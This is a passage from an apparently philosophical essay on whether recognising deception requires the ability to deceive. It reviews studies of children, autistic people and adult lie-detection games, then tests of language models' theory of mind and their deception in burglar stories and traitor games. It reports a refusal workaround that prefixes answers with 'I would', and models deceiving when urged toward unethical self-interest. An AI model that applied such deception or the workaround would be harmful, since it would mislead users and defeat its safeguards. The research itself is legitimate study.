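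The lessons about beliefs helped, which suggests that poor self-control was not the whole problem. The objection about the Smarties tube applies here too, because a child who practises answering questions about false beliefs also practises holding back the obvious answer. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that understanding other minds helps to *cause* lying, because the researchers changed the children's understanding rather than just measuring it. It does not show whether the trained children also became better at detecting other people's lies.

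*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to both explanations. The study tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were just under four years old on average. Inhibitory control predicted how their lying developed, as did two simple parts of theory of mind: understanding that people can want different things, and understanding that someone who has not seen something may not know about it. False-belief understanding did not predict it.

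This makes sense if children can begin to lie with very little understanding of other people's minds. A child who knows that her opponent wants the treat and that he has not seen where it is may try to send him the wrong way, without being able to say what he will then believe. Zhao and colleagues also found that lying predicted later progress in understanding how people's beliefs affect their emotions, so children may learn about minds partly by lying.

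However, *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that false-belief understanding was related to lying among 109 preschoolers aged three to five, at least when the lie helped someone else to win. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes the findings on theory of mind and children's dishonesty as mixed. In some of the research it reviews, false-belief understanding predicted whether preschoolers lied, while the more advanced ability to work out what one person thinks another believes predicted whether they could keep the lie consistent afterwards.

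A child who stays honest in an experiment may be unable to lie, or may have learned that she shouldn't. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, five-year-olds were better than four-year-olds at identifying untrue statements but less likely to predict that they would lie themselves. They also relied more on truthfulness when judging whether a statement was right or wrong.

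Researchers looking for a child who understands deception but cannot practise it would have to show that the same child sees through other people's tricks and fails at her own for lack of self-control. Passing a false-belief task does not show that she sees through tricks, because she can understand that her friend is wrong about the Smarties tube without realising that anybody meant to mislead him. If the inhibition explanation is right, children who understand deception but cannot practise it quite likely exist, but researchers could not identify one from the windows task alone.

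### Locking the box and lying about it

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, among other things, and varies greatly from person to person. Many autistic children find false-belief tasks difficult, so researchers expected them to find deception difficult too.

In 1992 Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared two ways of keeping a sweet from a thief. In the sabotage task, children could physically block him by locking the box. In the deception task, they had to influence his beliefs, for example by telling him that the box was locked. A child who wants to keep the sweet and understands the game, but does not know how to influence a belief, should succeed at sabotage and fail at deception.

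Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 studies in *Deceptive behaviour in autism* and reported that autistic children were effective saboteurs but generally did worse than comparison groups when they had to lie or point to the wrong place. Most of those with the verbal ability of a four- or five-year-old failed a deception task that most non-autistic four-year-olds passed. Of the five autistic participants with the verbal ability of a seven- to twelve-year-old, three passed. Once the analysis took false-belief understanding into account, being autistic no longer predicted failure. Sodian and Frith concluded that the difficulty lay in theory of mind, not in self-control or in understanding the game.

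However, the comparison between the tasks is not quite fair, because the deception task may have demanded more self-control as well as more understanding. People have a strong habit of pointing to where things are, but they have no automatic urge to leave a box unlocked when a thief approaches.

Another experiment in the review tested this by removing the opponent from the windows task, so participants still had to point to the empty box to win but had no one to deceive. If autistic participants struggled because they had to think about the opponent's beliefs, this change should have helped. They did no better, and the researchers suggested that the main problem in such tasks might be controlling attention and action. In a later study with a simplified, automated version, autistic children performed equally well whether the opponent was deceived, not deceived or absent. These researchers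 could not decide between the explanations and suspected that they had made the task too easy.

People can fail the windows task even without an opponent, so they can fail it for reasons unrelated to deception. Those who failed may still not have understood deception, because a person could lack both the concept and the self-control. The result therefore weakens Sodian and Frith's explanation, but it does not identify the people the inhibition account predicts, who understand deception and still fail the task.

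Some participants showed the opposite pattern and deceived without seeming to understand how the deception worked. In one game, players hid an object and could lay a false trail or wipe out the real one, then lie about where the object was. Six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults deceived their opponent. When the experimenters asked where the opponent would look, only two of those six answered correctly, compared with 12 of the 15 non-autistic children who had deceived him. The other four may have learned which moves win the game without thinking about the opponent's beliefs. But in another study that asked a similar follow-up question, ten of 12 autistic participants deceived the opponent, and seven of them predicted where he would look. The autistic participants did not differ significantly from the non-autistic children.

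Outside such games, many autistic children lie readily. Several experimenters told a child not to look at an object, left the child alone with it, and later asked whether the child had looked. In the studies that Bagnall and colleagues reviewed, the proportion of autistic children who peeked and then denied it ranged from half of 16 participants to 93 per cent of 15. To keep up the lie, a child also had to pretend not to know what the object was when asked. Autistic children did this significantly less often than other children in three of the studies, while a fourth found no difference. When experimenters gave children a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it, most of the autistic children said yes, as convincingly as the others.

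A child who denies looking and then names the toy can try to deceive, but she cannot yet keep up the lie when asked an obvious question. The review suggests that the overall pattern reflects difficulty more than unwillingness, since so many of the children tried to deceive.

They also warn that the results depend heavily on who took part. The autistic participants were 13 years old on average, and in many studies their verbal ability was well below their age. Adults without such difficulties often do better. In *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues, 2020), autistic and non-autistic adults played a computerised deception game. The autistic players were as likely as the non-autistic players to deceive and to detect deception, and more likely in complex cases. They deceived less often at first and took longer to detect deception, but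 they were quicker to learn to deceive. Van Tiel and colleagues suggest that the autistic players may have worked out the other player's perspective by conscious, effortful reasoning.

The opponent in this game was a computer, and Bagnall and colleagues question whether misleading something without beliefs counts as deception. It does not under the definition used for the waitress who wrote to the Chinese Room. The game still tests much of the planning that deception involves, though the lack of a human opponent may have made that planning easier. In one experiment, autistic children learned a deception game faster when they believed their opponent was a computer than when they believed it was a person.

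Some autistic adults report concealing their diagnosis to avoid stigma. Others describe a strong moral and even physical aversion to lying. People with this aversion may still understand dishonesty very well, so researchers who use a laboratory game that rewards lying could mistake their reluctance for inability.

One study in the review measured something close to both recognising and producing deception in the same autistic children. Those who learned more quickly to distrust a deceptive opponent also learned more quickly to deceive, with a correlation of 0.52 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) after the researchers allowed for age and verbal ability. But a child can learn that following an opponent's signals makes her lose the game without understanding that he intends to mislead her, just as a firefly could learn to avoid dim flashes.

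### Liars and judges in a circle

Adults provide a better test of whether the two abilities draw on the same skill, since almost all adults have both to some degree. Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird published an experiment on this in 2012 and described it again in *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability* (2013). Fifty-one adults first recorded whether they agreed with statements such as "Smoking should be banned in all public places." They then sat in circles of five or six and took turns to speak for about 20 seconds, giving either their real opinion or the opposite one, as a card instructed. The others judged whether the speaker was lying. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

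The researchers needed a measure of lie detection that would not reward people just for being suspicious. They used

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the proportion of lies that a judge calls lies, *F* is the proportion of truths that she calls lies, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A judge who calls 60 per cent of lies and 40 per cent of truths lies scores about 0.5. One who calls 60 per cent of both lies scores zero, because her verdicts do not depend on what she hears. Each speaker gets a score from the same formula, calculated from the other players' verdicts on him. For a speaker a *low* score is good, since it means that his listeners could not tell his lies from his truths.

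People whose lies were harder to distinguish from their truths also tended to be better at detecting lies (the two scores had a correlation of −0.35). Neither score was related to intelligence, empathy or the ability to identify one's own emotions. Wright and colleagues concluded that people have a "deception-general" ability that helps with both roles, and tentatively suggested that it comes from practice or from paying attention to other people.

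The same laboratory repeated the experiment with 75 adults and found a stronger correlation of −0.47 (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*). The researchers acknowledged that two earlier studies had found no relation between lying and lie detection, although liars and judges could not interact in those studies.

More recent work has made the finding look weaker. In a Romanian doctoral thesis, *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*, Turi (2025) used an adapted version of the game with 60 people from the general population and 80 prisoners. The relation appeared only in the general population group, although prisoners might be expected to have had more practice in both roles.

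| Experiment | Participants | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | 51 adults | −0.35 |
| Wright and colleagues, replication | 75 adults | −0.47 |
| Turi, general population | 60 adults | −0.28 |
| Turi, prisoners | 80 adults | 0.04 |

Turi describes the evidence from the general population as weak and the evidence that prisoners lack a shared ability as moderate. The plausible ranges for the two groups overlap (−0.52 to −0.02 and −0.18 to 0.27), so the study does not clearly establish that prisoners are different. In *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the published version, the researchers say the association was "not particularly strong" and seems to depend heavily on context.

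### How much do judges differ?

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo raised a more basic difficulty in a 2008 meta-analysis of 247 samples of people judging whether strangers were lying. After correcting for chance, they found that people hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of less than one percentage point. People differed much more in how detectable their own lies were, and in how honest they seemed whether or not they were lying. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports a similar pattern among 117 judges, who were right 55.7 per cent of the time. Differences between the judges were too unreliable to measure an ability, while differences between the speakers were highly reliable.

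If people show almost no real differences in their ability to detect lies, that ability can hardly correlate with skill in lying. Wright's group could answer that people watched recordings in most earlier research, and that face-to-face games may reveal differences that don't show up with videos. In an earlier meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, only 9 per cent of studies involved any real interaction between liar and judge.

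The spread of scores in the 2015 replication offers limited support for this answer. Each player judged 64 statements. If everybody had simply guessed, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percentage points. The actual figure was 9.4 points, which is more than guessing would produce. But players in different circles judged different speakers, so some of them may have scored well because they sat with bad liars. Average accuracy was 51.5 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance. A correlation involving a skill that the group as a whole barely showed needs confirmation from other laboratories, and Turi's results confirm it only weakly.

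The speaker's score also measures only how well listeners can tell his lies from his truths, which is narrower than success in deceiving. A speaker whom nobody ever believes gets the same score as one whom everybody always believes, because listeners judge his lies and his truths alike in both cases, even though only the second speaker has deceived anyone. The researchers measured general credibility separately, and in the first experiment it had no significant relation to lie detection.

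A judge in this game also needs less understanding than the doctor in the emergency department. All the players knew that speakers would sometimes argue for opinions they didn't hold, and that speakers wanted to be believed. Once a judge decided that a speaker didn't believe what he was saying, she did not have to work out what he intended. She might even have judged more accurately by timing how long speakers took to begin, since in the first experiment they took 6.5 seconds on average to begin a lie and 4.6 to begin a truthful statement.

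That delay suggests how lying and detecting lies might share a skill, since a person who knows that liars hesitate can listen for hesitation in others and avoid it herself. In the replication, speakers whose lies began almost as promptly as their truths were harder to catch. Ryle would have expected some overlap between the two abilities, since he thought that following a performance draws on the same knowledge as giving one. But the overlap is far from complete. In the replication, people who considered lying more acceptable were better at lying but no better at detecting lies. The two scores shared only about 12 per cent of their variation in the first experiment and 22 per cent in the second, as measured by the squared correlation.

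Even a much stronger correlation could not show that recognising deception entails being able to deceive. A correlation measures how two abilities vary together across a group, whereas the entailment holds only if nobody can recognise deception without being able to deceive. The entailment could hold even if the correlation were zero. For example, anyone who can run can also stand, but the fastest runners are not necessarily the people who can stand for longest.

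These experiments also could not have produced a counterexample, because every player lied when their card required it. A researcher looking for one would need to test whether people who cannot lie even when they want to can still detect other people's lies. The woman who turns scarlet whenever she lies comes close to being such a person. If she joined one of Wright's circles and caught every liar in it, she would be a single point far from the trend on the graph, and the correlation across the whole group would hardly change.

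## Evidence from language models

Language models show no physical signs of deception, and researchers can put the same question to them in hundreds of different stories. This makes models convenient for studying the gap between working out what someone believes and using that knowledge, and the gap between recognising deception and practising it. Both gaps are hard to isolate in people. Researchers often use words such as "infer" and "deceive" for patterns in a model's output, without claiming that the model has beliefs or intentions.

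### The bag of popcorn

The first tests borrowed the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the results in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In a 2024 study, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. Michal Kosinski, who ran the study, had forty new tasks written for it, because the well-known ones were probably in the model's training data and a model could pass those by repeating answers from that data.

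Tomer Ullman had already cast doubt on such successes in 2023. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. In many cases like this, GPT-3.5, an older model, passed the original task but still attributed a false belief to the person in the altered one. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not have a theory of mind.

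In 2025 Pi and colleagues analysed the errors models made on Ullman's tasks and found that many had little to do with beliefs. The models failed to infer that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. A system that has learned about bags only from text might track people's beliefs quite well and still misjudge what they can see.

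Ullman's examples weaken the evidence that GPT-3.5 could track beliefs, since it may have passed the original tasks by matching their familiar wording, but they do not prove that it lacked the ability. Other researchers have suggested that we should expect a machine that takes in the world differently from people to show a different form of theory of mind. That is a fair warning against expecting a machine to make human mistakes, but if every failure counts as a sign of some other form of understanding, no test could provide evidence that the machine lacks understanding.

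### Mouldy crisps

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked models what a character knows and what she will do. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. One question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. Another is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. For the last question, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether that was reasonable. The study used 1,147 such stories, each judged valid by all three human checkers. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

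| Model | Released | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, added in a later revision, was almost always right about what the character knew, but it mispredicted her behaviour in more than a third of the stories. The table includes no model released in 2026, so it may understate what the best current systems can do.

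GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent is much worse than guessing. It must have been relying on something that consistently led to the wrong answer, most likely the fact about the mould, which the story reveals to the model but not to Mary. A longer answer from GPT-4o supports this. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, though the story gives him no reason to suspect one. It predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

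If a model answers that Mary is unaware of the mould but predicts that she will report it, there is reason to doubt that it knows she is unaware and merely fails to use that knowledge. We would wonder whether a person who gave both answers knew what "aware" meant. Functionalists have a particular reason to worry, because on their theory, thinking that Mary is unaware of the mould partly consists in expecting her to behave accordingly.

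In a further test, Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt before asking about her behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and its score on reasonableness from 24.9 to 84.1. It could evidently infer from Mary's ignorance what she would do, but had often failed to consider her ignorance unless asked about it. The reminder helped GPT-4o less. Its score on behaviour rose to 82.8 per cent, but it was still wrong about reasonableness more than half the time.

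### Predicting rock and losing to it

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Researchers usually assume that people who have the first will use it when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this about language models, and they tested the assumption with rock, paper, scissors.

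The model played 100 rounds against an opponent who made the same move every time. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to play paper. The researchers measured how far the model fell short of this by its average regret,

(1/*T*) × Σ (*r*\* − *r*),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *r*\* is the reward for the best possible move in each round and *r* is the reward the model actually got. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins therefore has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1.

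Mistral's Mixtral model predicted 96.7 per cent of its opponent's moves. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had always played the move that beat its prediction, but its actual regret was 0.54. The largest Llama 2 model predicted just as well, but its regret was 0.97, barely better than random play. Random play is sound against a clever opponent who looks for patterns, but it misses easy wins against one who always plays rock.

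The researchers told a later model, Llama 3, exactly which move was coming, but it still had a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program without this help. Poor prediction was therefore not the main obstacle. By contrast, a version of DeepSeek-R1 played very well, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7 per cent of the moves correctly when asked. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54, so its good play must have come from something else. It did much worse, with a regret of 0.91, against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own moves.

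These results are better evidence about using a prediction than about understanding a mind. Someone who has watched an opponent play rock fifty times can expect rock again without considering what the opponent believes. More recent tests are meant to give models something richer to predict. *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to conversations, testing whether a model can use what it infers about a speaker's state of mind to forecast how the dialogue will go. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in an environment.

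A similar gap appears in tasks where there is no other mind to consider. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 a set of buttons with different, partly random rewards and asked it to choose between them using a standard method. The method scores each button by its average reward so far, adds a bonus if the player has seldom tried it, and picks the button with the highest total. The largest version of Gemma 2 identified the right button in its written working 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, however, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

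Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The model was like Ryle's literary critics, who could not follow their own rules, but its task was easier than writing good prose. It only had to type the name of the button it had just worked out. Further training with rewards for good choices narrowed the gap, so it does not seem to be permanent in such systems. The gap appeared in a task about buttons, which also suggests that some failures on stories like Mary's have nothing specifically to do with minds.

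### A burglar who expects a trick

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on stories much like the one about the guard and the burglar. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but he ran the tests in July 2023, so the results describe early models. In the simplest story, a burglar asks which room contains an expensive item, and the model has to say which room it would point to. It should choose the wrong room to protect the item.

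In the second-order version, a friend has told the model that the burglar knows it plans to trick him. The model should now tell the truth, like the guard whose burglar reverses her answers. Hagendorff also gave the models matching stories in which they only had to predict where a person would look after bad advice, with or without a warning about the trick.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
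| Predict where a trusting person will look | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Mislead a trusting burglar | 89.6% | 98.3% |
| Predict where a person who has heard about the trick will look | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Mislead a burglar who has heard about the trick | 5.8% | 11.7% |

GPT-4 nearly always predicted that someone who had heard about the trick would ignore the advice. But when it had to advise such a burglar itself, it usually named the wrong room, so he would ignore the advice and go to the valuables. It did better, at 62.1 per cent, when it had to mislead the burglar by labelling a box. Hagendorff noticed that the models often lost track of which item was where, so some of these failures may be memory errors. When he told the models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, GPT-4's score for misleading the suspicious burglar rose from 11.7 to 70 per cent, while ChatGPT's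 stayed very low.

This is a gap between predicting the effect of a deception and carrying one out. It is not quite a gap between recognising deception and producing it, because in these stories the models were always giving the false advice and nobody was trying to deceive them.

The experiment also shows that a model's deception can depend heavily on aims that somebody else supplies. The burglar stories state that the model wants to keep him from the valuables. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and the aim, GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in only 0.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 59.6 per cent after instructions that encouraged it to pursue its own interests by unethical means. ChatGPT tended at first to refuse to help with anything illegal, and Hagendorff got round this by telling it to begin its answer with "I would". A model that answers honestly may therefore be able to deceive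 but unwilling to, like the woman who refuses on principle to lie to the murderer, and its score may be a poor measure of its ability. Hagendorff makes no claims about the models' inner states and calls their behaviour "functional deception", meaning that they produce output as if they had intentions.

### Traitors and impostors

Social-deduction games test both deception and the ability to detect it, because a few players hide secret identities that the others try to uncover. In an early example, *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), models played a game in which one player murders the others and the survivors discuss whom to banish. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued more persuasively.

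In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) ran ten games with each of three models. Every game had three traitors, who knew one another's identities, and seven "faithful" players, who did not know who the traitors were. Each night the traitors eliminated a faithful player, and each day everybody talked and then voted someone out. Curvo scored deception by the proportion of traitors who survived to the end, and detection by the proportion of faithful players' votes that went to a traitor.

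GPT-4o's traitors survived 93 per cent of the time, but its faithful players voted for a traitor only 10 per cent of the time. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, traitors survived 33 per cent of the time, and faithful players voted for a traitor about 55 per cent of the time. Curvo suggests that as models advance, their skill at deceiving may grow faster than their skill at detecting deception.

GPT-4o's detection score is worse than chance. At the first vote, a faithful player choosing at random among the eight others would pick one of the three traitors 37.5 per cent of the time, and the odds improve in later votes if all the traitors survive. So the traitors, or something else in the conversation, led the faithful players away from the right answer.

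However, every player in a game was the same model, so the two scores are not independent. Traitors survive when the faithful vote for the wrong people, and GPT-4o's traitors may have done well only because their opponents were also GPT-4o. The traitors in all three sets of games also voted as a bloc, while GPT-4o's faithful players split their votes more than the others did, which would help the traitors even if they lied badly. Games that put GPT-4o's traitors against DeepSeek-V3's faithful players would separate these explanations. Curvo's platform allows such games, but these first experiments did not include any.

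Several groups have used the video game Among Us to study deception by language models. In the game, hidden impostors sabotage a crew and then try to avoid suspicion at meetings. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed what models said in 1,100 games. The impostors gave slightly more explanations and denials than the crew, but they mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure, but this rarely helped them win. Equivocation is closer to Mary's remark about Valentino's illness than to Ibbieta's false directions, and it suits a speaker who fears being caught out.

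All these studies focus on what the players say. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into Minecraft, a three-dimensional game where models receive images, walk around, carry out tasks and attack one another. A model can mislead others by what it does, as Kant's man does when he packs a bag for a journey he won't make.

In *The Traitors*, GPT-4o was better at deceiving than at detecting deception, but the other two models tested were not. In Hagendorff's stories, GPT-4 was far better at predicting the outcome of a trick than at adapting one to a suspicious victim. These results suggest that a model can score well on one ability and badly on the other, but they do not support a general rule about which comes first.

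### What a follower of Searle can learn from the scores

Searle's argument does not depend on how well a program performs. Perfect scores on all these tests would therefore give him no more reason to change his mind than the Turing test results did, and GPT-5's mistakes about Mary do not support his view either.

Searle's followers also cannot use the scores to decide whether recognising deception entails being able to deceive. By their standard, no model has recognised or attempted a deception, so a model that votes correctly but lies badly is not a counterexample. They can accept only that a model can produce correct votes without producing convincing lies.

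Functionalists can learn more from these results, because they think understanding depends on how a system is organised. If models kept sheets like those the operator uses to catch the waitress's lie, SimpleToM's results would suggest that some can fill in the sheet of beliefs when a question mentions what someone knows, but use the sheet of facts when asked what that person will do. A functionalist should count that against the claim that these models understand such stories, and should count it as progress if later models stop making this mistake. But the sheets are only a guess based on the models' answers. Two systems could make the same mistakes for different reasons, just as Block's table of conversations and a thinking person could give the same right answers in different ways.

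### Looking inside

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the internal workings of models can provide evidence of understanding that behaviour alone does not. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They then look for mechanisms that make such connections at three levels: a single concept, facts about the world, and a general principle that explains many facts.

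Their main example at the level of concepts is a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when the model received pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in various languages and under various descriptions. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't just a pattern for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The pattern therefore helped produce what the model wrote, rather than merely accompanying it.

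At the level of principles, they cite a phenomenon called grokking. A model may spend much of a long training run only memorising its examples, then quite suddenly begin to get new ones right. Its internal structure usually becomes simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule. Block's machine could never do this, because it has only a list of answers.

This is better evidence than a test score because it concerns how the model produces its answer. It may also explain uneven scores. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model contains both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts. If so, a model might answer the question about Mary's knowledge in one way and the question about her behaviour in another, and there would be no single answer to whether it understands people.

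Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who says that any system good at predicting text about San Francisco will contain some internal pattern that correlates with the bridge, and that this correlation does not make the pattern *about* the bridge. They answer that the pattern plays a causal role in the model's success. They also report an argument that training selects such patterns for their effects and so gives them a function, which means that a model can apply them wrongly. This argument resembles Dretske's view that states get their content through learning, and it partly supplies the connections that Fodor thought a machine would need.

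Searle could reply, as he did about simulated networks, that a computer running one is still running a program. Given an enormous amount of time, the operator could do the model's calculations by hand. If an engineer asked him in English to hold certain numbers at ten times their usual maximum, he would end up copying out the Chinese for "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". He would see the pattern as more syntax and could not tell from his arithmetic that it had anything to do with a bridge.

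*A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes this. It argues that the middle layers of a model work with meanings and not with symbols, since text in almost any human language can produce much the same internal patterns. That is a good reason to think the patterns do not simply follow the shapes of words. But Searle's definition of syntax covers numbers as well as Chinese characters. With syntax defined so broadly, nothing that researchers find inside a digital computer could count against his premise, so nothing they find gives a reason to accept it either. The operator's failure to find a bridge in the numbers is as inconclusive as his failure to understand Chinese after memorising the rules.

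A pattern for a bridge reveals little about deception. A more relevant experiment would look for a pattern that tracks what a speaker believes, separately from what is true, and then suppress it. If the model became worse at both detecting lies and telling them, the two abilities would share a mechanism, which Wright's games with human players could only suggest. If it still lied fluently but could no longer tell when others were lying, a functionalist would have good evidence that the two abilities are separate.
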